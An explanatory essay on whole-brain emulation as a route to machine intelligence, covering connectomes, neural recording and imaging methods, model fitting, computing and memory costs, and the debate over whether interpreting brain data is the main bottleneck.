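# Whole-brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence, and whether interpreting brain data is the bottleneck

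## What emulating a brain means and what data it needs

Whole-brain emulation, popularly called uploading, means running a computer model that reproduces the workings of a brain's neurons and connections closely enough to behave as the brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the standard version of the idea, which is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it. A working model of a human brain would be software with human abilities, so emulation is one possible route to machine intelligence. Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any animal's brain, and researchers disagree about what the obstacle is. Some point to the data, some point to the work of interpreting it, and some expect other kinds of AI to arrive first and make the question irrelevant.

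### Neurons, spikes and wiring diagrams

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It collects input on branching fibres, the dendrites, and sends output down a long fibre, the axon. The usual signal is the spike, or action potential: a jump in the voltage across the cell's membrane that lasts about a millisecond and travels along the axon. One spike looks much like another, so what matters is when they come and how often. In the 1920s the physiologist Edgar Adrian found that a sensory nerve fibre fires faster when the stimulus is stronger. (Not every neuron spikes. In the worm *C. elegans* most seem to signal with smoothly varying voltages instead.)

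An axon passes its signal on at a synapse, where it releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The chemical crosses a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and makes the receiving cell more likely to fire at an excitatory synapse, or less likely at an inhibitory one. Synapses differ in strength, and use changes their strength. Learning and memory depend on lasting changes of this kind, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Some neurons also pass current directly to one another through tiny pores called gap junctions, and many release slower-acting chemicals called neuromodulators, which spread through the tissue and change how whole groups of cells respond.

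A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first one, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986 after years of tracing neurons by hand. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) covers the worm and four other species. These five species come up throughout the debate.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
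|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 days old | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

The fly's neuron count covers only the brain. Counts are higher when they include the nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a mammal's spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025) reports 166,691 neurons in the brain and nerve cord together. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) describes that connectome as the largest map of any brain to date.

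### Emulation and simulation

The word emulation comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run software written for another by imitating the other machine's low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom carried the word over to brains. A simulation, in their usage, matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results. They give a formal version too. Let a system have a state x that changes step by step under a rule f, given inputs I, and let a further rule g turn the state into outputs O:

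x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with its own rules F and G, simulates this one if it starts in a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, apart from how the states are labelled. No model of a brain could strictly meet this definition, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a minute error at the start grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay below the level of noise already present in the brain, so that the model behaves in a way the original might have.

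A computer emulator copies what the processor does to the bits in memory and ignores the electronics underneath. Nobody knows which details of a brain an emulation could similarly ignore. Modeling neurons and synapses may be enough, or a faithful model may also need particular molecules or the brain's non-neuronal cells. Definitions of emulation therefore usually include the qualifier "at a chosen level of detail".

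Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, and many different brains could have produced the same text.

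For Zanichelli and colleagues, a model counts as an emulation only if it covers approximately all the neurons, rests on an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, includes a diversity of cell types, represents each neuron at least as a point that integrates its inputs, and runs at the timescale of spikes. They define "whole brain" as 90 per cent of the neurons in one version of their report and 95 per cent in another. They measure faithfulness separately, so a model can meet all these requirements and still be a poor likeness. Plasticity is not on the list, so a model that cannot learn could apparently qualify too. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons, who led the work on the report, would also require plasticity and modulatory systems such as hormones, and finds no existing model that has every component.

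### From a living animal to a running model

Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain, so researchers have to record whatever they want to know about that animal's neural activity while it is still alive.

One way to record neural activity is to insert electrodes, which pick up the voltage changes of nearby neurons with millisecond precision. Schons compares them to microphones dangling over a conference room. The electrodes detect individual spikes, but only from the few hundred to few thousand cells closest to them. Inserting them damages tissue, and it is often hard to work out which neuron produced which signal.

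Calcium imaging detects the calcium that rushes into a neuron when it fires. Researchers alter the animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and they film the glow through a microscope. This method can record far more cells than electrodes can, up to about a million in the cortex of a mouse. But the glow outlasts the spike, taking about 150 milliseconds to fade by half with one common sensor, and most recordings take only 1 to 30 pictures a second, so spikes in quick succession blur together. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so the method can't image anything deeper than about 1.3 millimetres.

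Voltage imaging uses sensors in the cell membrane that respond directly to voltage. It can show single spikes and the smaller fluctuations that never become spikes, both of which calcium imaging tends to miss. However, the signal is faint because a membrane holds much less sensor than the inside of a cell. The strong light needed to compensate harms the tissue, so sessions typically last minutes, while calcium imaging can run for hours.

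All three methods measure little of the brain's chemistry. Sensors exist for perhaps 12 to 15 neuromodulators and related molecules, out of hundreds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons simultaneously and individually; the closest have reached about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm.

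Researchers can also run perturbation experiments, in which they switch chosen neurons on or off and measure how the others respond. They usually do the switching with optogenetics, giving the neurons light-sensitive channels and then shining light on them. Two neurons that always fire together may be driving each other or both following a third. Silencing one of them may show which is happening, which recording alone often can't do.

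After the recordings, researchers kill the animal and perfuse its brain with chemicals that preserve its structure. They then remove the brain and cut it up. The thinnest axons they need to see are about 50 nanometres across, but an ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish things less than about 250 nanometres apart.

Electron microscopy gets around this by using electrons instead of light, on tissue stained with heavy metals and cut or milled into layers tens of nanometres thick or less. The images show membranes and synapses in fine detail, and nearly every existing connectome comes from them. But they are greyscale and show little about which neurotransmitters, receptors and ion channels a cell has. Those molecules help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires.

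Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can resolve the synapses. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, commonly stretching it 4 to 16 times in each direction. Fluorescent labels can mark chosen proteins in the same sample, which supplies some of the molecular information that electron microscopy misses. The method has not yet been used at large scale. A leading demonstration of dense tracing, in mouse cortex, covered about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

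Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron through them. At 20 nanometres a layer, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can end the trace early or send it down the wrong path. People check the traces to produce the connectome.

To turn a connectome into a running simulation, researchers assign equations to its neurons and synapses and adjust the parameters until the model behaves like the recorded brain. It helps greatly if the recordings and the wiring come from the same individual, because brains differ. Even in the worm, whose nervous system is known for its uniformity, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can vary between animals of the same age. Datasets that combine recordings and wiring from one animal are rare. Schons reports that in the most ambitious whole-brain attempt, a collaboration between Harvard,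 the Janelia research campus and Google recorded some 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope.

Finally, the model needs a virtual or robotic body. Sights, smells and touches must activate its sensory neurons, and its motor neurons must move the body, which changes the sensory input. Researchers can then compare the model's neural activity with recordings they did not use to fit it, and its behavior with the real animal's.

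### Three jobs that go by the name of interpretation

When people say that neuroscience has more data than it can interpret, they may mean any of three different jobs by "interpret". The circuit that controls a fruit fly's response to sugar helps distinguish them. Taste neurons detect the sugar, other neurons in the brain pass the signal along, and the fly feeds.

Reconstruction turns microscope images into a wiring diagram. For the feeding circuit, that means finding which cells the taste neurons connect to, which cells those connect to in turn, and by how many synapses. Tracing software typically errs by splitting one neuron into several fragments or merging several neurons into one. A merge in the wrong place would give a taste neuron connections that belong to its neighbour. Correcting these errors, called proofreading, takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for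 a large mouse neuron, by Schons's figures. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, puts the human labour in that map at 44 years, even with AI doing much of the tracing. Still, the job has a right answer, because two stretches of axon either belong to the same cell or do not.

Model fitting takes in the wiring diagram, along with whatever recordings exist, and gives out a set of equations with numbers in them. The simplest equation in common use for a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

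τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

Here u is the neuron's voltage, u_rest the voltage it drifts back to without input, I(t) the current arriving through its synapses, R the membrane's resistance and τ the time scale of the drift. When u crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and u resets. The connectome shows which neurons can send current to this one, and the size or number of synapses gives a fair hint of how much. The connectome does not directly supply τ, R or the threshold, and researchers working from electron microscope images have to infer even whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory.

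In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a similar model of the whole fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. They fed artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread along the wiring. According to Schons, the firing patterns agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies. The model did not simulate flight, courtship or learning, and most of the virtual brain stayed silent so that it would not interfere with feeding.

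A good match of this sort does not prove that the numbers are right, because quite different values can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues cite this as a reason for perturbation experiments, which drive a circuit into states it would not reach by itself and so rule out some of the candidate values.

Explanation uses all of the above to produce an account that people can follow of how the circuit computes what it does. For the fly, it might describe how certain cells combine the opposing signals from sweet and bitter tastes, and how hunger changes the balance between them. Running the model doesn't provide such an account, since someone could have every number correct and still not know why the circuit is built as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom made this distinction in 2008, separating knowledge of how a piece of brain is organised and responds from an understanding of why it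 is organised that way.

Models that fit the data used to explain it more often than they do now. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the spike, an example given in an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, predicted the spike's shape and also explained it as the interplay of sodium rushing into the cell and potassium leaving more slowly. The essay argues that AI is now separating prediction from understanding. Another piece in The Transmitter raises the question of whether large models of neural data will ever yield anything as portable as Newton's laws, which can be used to explain to a child why pulling in the arms makes a spinning chair go faster.

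Neuroscientists have not settled whether networks trained to predict brain activity will also help to explain the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over this question. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such networks in 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network that learned to predict the responses of neurons in mouse visual cortex from 900 minutes of recordings, with no explicit wiring information. By their definition, this network is a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate it becomes.

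The claim that interpretation is the bottleneck is unclear unless we know which kind of interpretation is meant. Software takes over more of the tracing needed for reconstruction every year, but researchers cannot agree on whether their best predictive models explain anything. People who disagree about the bottleneck can therefore both be right if one means reconstruction and the other means explanation. An emulation needs reconstruction and fitting, but whether it needs explanation is disputed. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that a complete inventory of parts, with the local rules by which they change, would be enough. Others worry that no inventory is ever complete, and that choosing what to leave out already requires some understanding of what the circuit is doing.

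## The case that a copied brain would be intelligent software

The argument that an emulated brain would be intelligent does not depend on any theory of intelligence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Brains produce intelligent behavior through physical processes.
2. A computer can calculate those processes, or at least every part of them that affects behavior.
3. At some level of detail coarser than single molecules, a model can leave out everything finer and still behave as the brain does.
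4. Researchers can read the detail at that level from an actual brain.
5. So a program that reproduced this detail, and received suitable input, would be about as intelligent as the brain it came from.

Few scientists dispute that brains work by physical processes, and the argument may not depend on that premise. Sandberg and Bostrom call physicalism a convenient assumption but not a necessary one, since mental properties could still appear in an emulation under some theories in which the mind is not physical. They think an emulation good enough to do every task in some human job would require no strong metaphysical commitments. Whether an emulation would be conscious is a separate question from whether it would be intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom treat consciousness as a success criterion separate from behavior and ability, and do not examine it.

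### Understanding the parts without the whole

Robin Hanson, an economist who attended the 2007 Oxford workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, has argued for emulation along these lines since the 1990s. In Hanson's view, emulation requires scanners that record a brain's cells and connections in enough detail, models of how each type of cell responds to signals, and computers big enough to run the result, but it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Hanson compares the job to writing a computer emulator, which requires the programmer to know what the old machine's instructions do but not how its software works.

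Suppose, as in an example from Sandberg and Bostrom, that the brain combines the features of an object into one percept by making groups of neurons oscillate in step. If the oscillations arise from the properties of the neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons and connections will oscillate too, even if its builders have never heard of the theory. Sandberg and Bostrom say researchers still need some theory to recognize which data are relevant, and some knowledge of higher-level brain function to test whether the model is working. They expect a successful project to involve broad knowledge of low-level processes but much less than a full understanding of thought.

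Hanson's comparison makes this look easier than it is. It holds only if the brain has a suitable level of detail at which to copy it, and that is the most doubtful step in the argument. Engineers design a computer so that its instructions behave identically whatever the electrons are doing, and they document the design in a manual. Nobody designed the brain, and it may have no layer that works the same way regardless of the details beneath it.

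### Processes a computer might not be able to calculate

The claim that a computer can calculate what brains do rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis. This holds that a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, can compute anything that a physical process can compute. The thesis sets no limit on the resources required, so a calculation might be possible in principle and still need more memory than anyone could ever build.

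Some physicists have objected that the brain relies on quantum effects. Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff both proposed this in the late 1980s, and Hameroff located the effects in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain contains about 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored a single quantum bit and all were linked, an ordinary computer would need around 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits to represent their combined state, which is infeasible.

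The standard reply is that quantum states in warm tissue don't last long enough. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that they would break down within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons work on a scale of milliseconds, some ten orders of magnitude slower. Defenders of the quantum view answer that something in the cell may protect the states. If they were right, emulation would need a quantum computer and a new way of scanning, because no method yet conceived would capture the states. Sandberg and Bostrom add that if each cell had as much computing power as the theory implies, it would be hard to see why animals evolved large brains, which use a lot of energy.

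A more common doubt is that brains are analog and computers digital. Real numbers have endless decimal places, and a system that used them all could in theory compute things that no Turing machine can. Noise makes this implausible for a brain. A computer that stores a signal in 16 bits can divide a range of 100 millivolts, roughly the height of a neuron's spike, into steps of about 1.5 microvolts. The background noise in recordings of the brain's electrical field is tens of microvolts, so any information in the further decimal places would be lost in it.

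Brains may also use randomness, for instance when a reaction involves so few molecules that chance determines whether it happens. A program can imitate this with a random number generator, unless the apparent noise carries information. Sandberg and Bostrom rate all three possibilities (quantum computation, analog computation and true randomness) as very unlikely to matter, which seems fair. A clear example of something people can do but no Turing machine could would be evidence against their view, but no such example is generally accepted.

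### Whether a cut-off exists

A model can ignore a system's fine detail when the system has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behavior depends little on exactly what happens at much smaller scales. Lasers have scale separation, so physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following each atom. Turbulent water lacks it, and nobody can predict its large eddies for long without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if the brain resembles turbulence in this respect.

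Small disturbances in a brain sometimes have large effects. For example, stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it has sensed. But a neuron is enormous compared with a molecule, and brains keep working even though heat jostles all their molecules and synapses fail to transmit many of the signals they receive. A brain that depended on the exact position of its molecules could not do that. This is a decent reason to think that a cut-off exists somewhere above single molecules. It doesn't show whether the cut-off lies at whole neurons, their branches, or the concentrations of particular proteins within a branch.

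Two results from 2026 suggest that the simplest models, which treat each neuron as a point, leave out too much detail. *科研人员发现单个神经元也能执行“智能计算”* (董, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a paper in *Science* from a team led by Xu Ninglong at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team found that the dendrites of a single neuron can carry out key steps of a computation that supports flexible behavior, steps that neuroscientists had usually attributed to networks. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) describes Israeli and Dutch research in which computer models indicated that single human neurons perform more complex computations than those of other mammals. If so, a simple neuron model that seems adequate in tests on mice could still fail for humans.

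Both results are consistent with a cut-off, because modelers can already represent computing dendrites. They divide the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage, and let current flow between neighbors. The Israeli and Dutch team drew its conclusion from computer models. But the findings mean that emulating each neuron takes more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, although detailed models use hundreds or thousands.

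An emulation might need many other ingredients, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged how likely each was to be necessary. They thought it would very likely need the short-term strengthening and weakening of synapses, along with neurotransmitters and ion channels that nobody had yet discovered. They expected these to be easy to add once known, because each mostly means a few more variables. They were less sure it would need chemicals that diffuse through the fluid between cells, or glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Glia can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and modeling them as finely as neurons would take at least ten times the storage. But their calcium signals take seconds or more, so the model could update them much less often.

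Researchers can find the cut-off by building models of the same circuit at several levels of detail and seeing where simplifying starts to change the behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend doing this first in worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can collect nearly all the data that might matter.

### Reading the detail from a brain

How hard it is to read enough detail from a brain depends on the level at which it must be modelled. A model of spiking neurons needs the wiring and a few properties of each cell and synapse. A model that includes proteins would need, on Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, the concentrations of about a thousand substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments. Coarser models require less data but more understanding, because somebody has to know what a whole brain region computes before replacing it with code. At the molecular level, physicists understand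 the components well, but nobody could collect the positions of 10²⁵ molecules.

One objection, which applies at any level, is that scanning a dead brain captures its structure but loses its activity. If a mind consisted of its ongoing activity, no scan of a preserved brain could recover it. But people whose brain activity stopped for a time after they nearly drowned in cold water have recovered and were still themselves, so long-term memories and abilities must survive in the structure. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation would lose only its memory of the period just before the scan.

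An emulation also doesn't have to copy a particular person to be intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an individual emulation, which retains most of one person's memories and skills, from a species-generic one, which shows the full range of normal human behavior and learning. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would need a less demanding scan, but without anyone's memories it would know no language or trade, so its usefulness would depend on whether it could learn.

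### Bodies and worlds

Brains develop and operate inside bodies, and people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. Circuits in the spinal cord also learn, and a person's motor skills fit the length and weight of their limbs. Hormones and other substances in the blood affect mood, hunger and attention. On this view, an isolated brain model would be damaged and perhaps incoherent.

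The reply is to give the emulation a simulated or robotic body and a world to act in, which would add little to the project. The spinal cord contains about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every ten thousand in the brain, so Sandberg and Bostrom think scanning and simulating it would add a negligible amount of work. They estimate that the body's chemistry involves 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules, whose levels mostly change over seconds rather than milliseconds. A virtual world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of what they estimate for a brain of simple spiking neurons. Physics engines built for robotics can now simulate muscles and contact with the ground, and they run on the same kinds of chips as the brain model would.

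An emulation with an imperfect body, such as one attached to a generic spinal cord, might have to relearn how to move. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest this could take months of subjective time, as rehabilitation does after an injury. But paralysed people can still reason, and so can people with artificial limbs or cochlear implants. Zanichelli and colleagues set out a longer dispute over whether an emulation needs its original body, and much of it concerns personal identity. To be intelligent, an emulation seems to need only a body that responds sensibly and a brain model plastic enough to adapt to it.

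### Levels of detail and what they cost

Sandberg and Bostrom divided possible brain models into eleven levels, from high-level programs that copy no neurons (level 1) to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). For most levels, they estimated the memory and speed needed to emulate a human brain in real time. They measured speed in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second, or FLOPS. They also forecast when a million dollars would buy a machine that fast, assuming either a faster or a slower trend in computer prices.

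| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (petabytes) | Speed (FLOPS) | Forecast year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 0.05 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, states of synapses | 8 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 1,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
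| 7 | The above, plus proteins and gene expression | 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants expected emulation to need something between level 4 and level 6. Two were more optimistic, and two others thought early emulations might need the states or positions of protein complexes, at levels 8 and 9. Even the range from 4 to 6 covers a factor of ten million in computing speed, so the poll mostly shows how little anyone knew about which level would be enough.

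The slower of the two price trends has held up better. For a project with a billion dollars, Sandberg and Bostrom moved their dates 11 years earlier on the faster trend and 19 years earlier on the slower one, putting a level 4 machine in 2008 or 2023. The American supercomputer El Capitan, which reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, dates from 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of a machine of that class at $600 million.

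Zanichelli and colleagues replaced the table with two worked scenarios. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which each take 4 to 40 operations to simulate per millisecond. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments and applies Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to each compartment, which takes a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per compartment per millisecond. It also includes synapses that temporarily strengthen or weaken with use. They find that the worm or the fly would fit on one modern GPU, a chip that performs thousands of calculations in parallel. A mouse would need a small cluster, and a human a very large one.

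Both scenarios need much less computing power than the 2008 figures for level 5, mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for about 10,000 compartments per neuron. Both also leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term plasticity, so neither model could form a lasting memory. If emulation requires thousands of compartments per neuron, the newer estimates will be too low by a factor of hundreds or more.

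### Why memory is the limit

A human brain has something like 170 trillion synapses. A simulation might use 16 to 18 bytes for each one, to store its strength, its recent history and the identity of the neuron it connects to. That adds up to about 3 petabytes, or 3 × 10¹⁵ bytes. The H100, a GPU that Nvidia designed for AI, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, or 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes. Holding the synapses therefore takes

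(3 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 37,500 chips.

Published estimates range from about 10,000 to 40,000 chips of this class, and Schons gives 20,000. The estimates differ because they allow different amounts of storage per synapse. Ten thousand chips can hold about 5 bytes for each of the 170 trillion synapses, and 40,000 can hold about 19, so the lower estimates work only if modelers can compress the synapse data heavily or discard the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work after either change.

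Fewer chips can do the arithmetic. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, so almost all synapses are idle at any given moment. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate cuts the total computation by several orders of magnitude. Most of the remaining computation simulates the neurons themselves. If a five-compartment neuron takes 5,000 operations per millisecond, 86 billion of them take about 4 × 10¹⁷ per second. An H100 can perform 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second, so about 6,400 would be enough in theory. The machine still has to store every synapse, including the idle ones.

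Without the event-driven method, the main difficulty is moving data. A conventional simulation updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, which means reading 3 petabytes 10,000 times a second. One H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so the job would take ten million chips, while the arithmetic would need perhaps 200,000. Schons likewise expects that 20,000 GPUs running a human brain would spend most of their time moving data.

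This gap has been growing for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the peak speed of processors has roughly tripled every two years, while the rate at which they can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 trillion FLOPS and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has 540 times as much memory.

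Event-driven simulation doesn't suit Hodgkin and Huxley's equations well, because they describe a voltage that changes continuously. It also saves less computation in dense networks where many neurons fire at once, and most software for simulating brains on GPUs doesn't yet support it properly. Intel's Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories, which uses chips designed for event-driven simulation, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is a little over one per cent of the neurons in a human brain and less than a thousandth of the synapses.

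At least two existing computers have enough memory to hold the 3 petabytes of synapse data. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes, and Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that the AI company xAI built, has about 8. If simple models are detailed enough, the hardware for one human emulation already exists, although the emulation might run slowly.

### The largest runs so far

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, but it ran much slower than real time. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a network of 86 billion spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. With the neurons firing about 7 times a second on average, each second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute. At 30 times a second, it took 118.8 seconds, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 1/120 of real speed. Schons reports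 that the run covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take about ten hours at 1/120 of real speed.

Communication caused most of the delay. A spike on one GPU may affect neurons on thousands of others, and the links between GPUs have limited capacity, so the processors waited for messages. The Fudan group had already tried to reduce the problem by choosing which neurons to place on which GPU and by routing the messages in two stages.

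The run was an impressive test of computing, but it was not an emulation in any useful sense, because nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain. The group extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which Schons describes as a million times too coarse to show single cells. The model also averaged fewer than 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. To check the calculation, the group embedded a small test network in the large one and compared its results with those of the same network on an ordinary computer. This can confirm that the machine solved the equations correctly, but not that the equations describe a brain.

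Later projects are larger or more detailed. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a whole-brain simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about twice the Fudan total, on the LineShine supercomputer. It cites an earlier simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) addresses how software creates the network's connections across all the GPUs before a simulation runs.

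Simulating more synapses does not make up for not knowing how the real ones are connected or how strong they are. Schons regards getting the data to set a model's parameters as the central problem, and the history of computing supports this. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, yet there is still no faithful emulation of the worm C. elegans, which has about 300.

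## The case that interpretation will lag the data by decades

Some neuroscientists expect brain data to accumulate much faster than anyone can interpret it. They reason that collecting data is an engineering problem, which money and better machines can speed up, while interpreting it depends on ideas that nobody can produce on schedule. On the most pessimistic version of this view, scientists could have complete maps of large brains for decades before understanding them.

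Collecting brain data has become much faster. In *From Pixels to Minds* (2026), Viren Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and Jeff Lichtman, who maps brains at Harvard, point out that the first wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system took a decade of manual work, while a later group finished eight in two years, a fortyfold speed-up. They have no reason to play down progress in their own field, yet they call interpretation an "even more formidable challenge".

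Interpretation can be slow even for one small experiment. In Nautilus, the neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts described recording 48 terabytes of data, or 13 trillion numbers, on how the visual parts of a rat's brain respond to movement. He found the experiments easier than interpreting the data, which he agonized over for a year. The finished account filled fewer than two dozen pages. A wiring diagram of one mouse brain would take up about 2 exabytes, some 40,000 times as much as his recordings.

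Large projects also have a reason to prefer collecting data to interpreting it. Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, reviewed a decade of these projects and noted that they can count the neurons they have recorded or the cubic millimeters they have mapped, but have no such measure for questions answered. A project that sets out to solve a scientific problem has vague milestones and no clear end point. It also has to fix much of its experimental design early, which makes it hard to change course when something interesting turns up.

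Fairhall's example is MindScope, which the Allen Institute in Seattle launched in 2012 to find out how the cells of the visual cortex and their connections give rise to perception. Nine years later the project had produced hundreds of papers and the most complete catalog yet of cell types in the cortex and thalamus, but how the cells produce perception was, in Fairhall's words, "still elusive".

Interpretation may lag partly because neuroscience has no general theory to test, a point Fairhall credits to Yves Frégnac's *Big data and the industrialization of neuroscience* (2017). Particle physicists can design an experiment to confirm or refute a fundamental theory, but neuroscientists have no equivalent experiment. They are tempted to collect another big dataset instead, though they don't agree on which one would transform the field. Fairhall and Frégnac also say that a full understanding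 must connect several levels: the algorithm the brain is using, the circuits that carry it out, and the resulting patterns of activity. Collecting more data about the circuits won't by itself reveal the algorithm.

The science historian Matthew Cobb made a similar complaint in a 2020 book excerpt, writing that understanding of the brain seemed to be nearing an impasse (discussed in Mind Matters' *We Will Never “Solve” the Brain*, 2020). He cited the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns, who thinks the field still lacks a framework for turning data into understanding. Lichtman had doubts as early as 2015, when he and his colleagues reconstructed a tiny volume of cortex in full and then asked whether the results justified the effort. The blog post *Reconstructing a brain* (2015) quotes them as writing that such technologies "do not necessarily make understanding the system any easier".

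### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave $100 million in 2003 to start the Allen Institute. In 2011 he and a colleague, Mark Greaves, published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay disputing Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence by 2045. They argued that meeting Kurzweil's date would require a massive acceleration in brain science, and that conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

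Allen and Greaves also proposed the "complexity brake", the idea that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes the passage in which they apply this to the brain. They argue that a computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution and the environment have refined each neural circuit individually. Researchers find more variation the closer they look, so understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

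If that is right, the lag could be worse than the relative speeds of collecting and interpreting data would suggest. Each new map would raise more questions than it settled, so the amount left to interpret would grow as the data came in.

But unpredictable breakthroughs can come early as well as late. If nobody can predict when ideas will come, the wait is very uncertain, and a confident forecast of a long one needs further argument. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* makes the related criticism that Allen's claims are purely qualitative, and that we cannot tell from slow progress and a distant goal whether researchers will reach it by a particular date.

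Allen and Greaves also expected the complexity brake to hold back artificial intelligence, because they thought nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Companies without that understanding have since built AI systems that do a great deal of skilled intellectual work. This shows that a lack of understanding can hold back engineering much less than Allen and Greaves expected, though it doesn't refute the complexity brake as a claim about brain science.

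### Where the decades come from

Nobody who makes this argument appears to have worked out how many years interpretation will lag. Jain and Lichtman give no figure, and neither does Fairhall. Allen and Greaves doubt Kurzweil's date but don't give a figure either.

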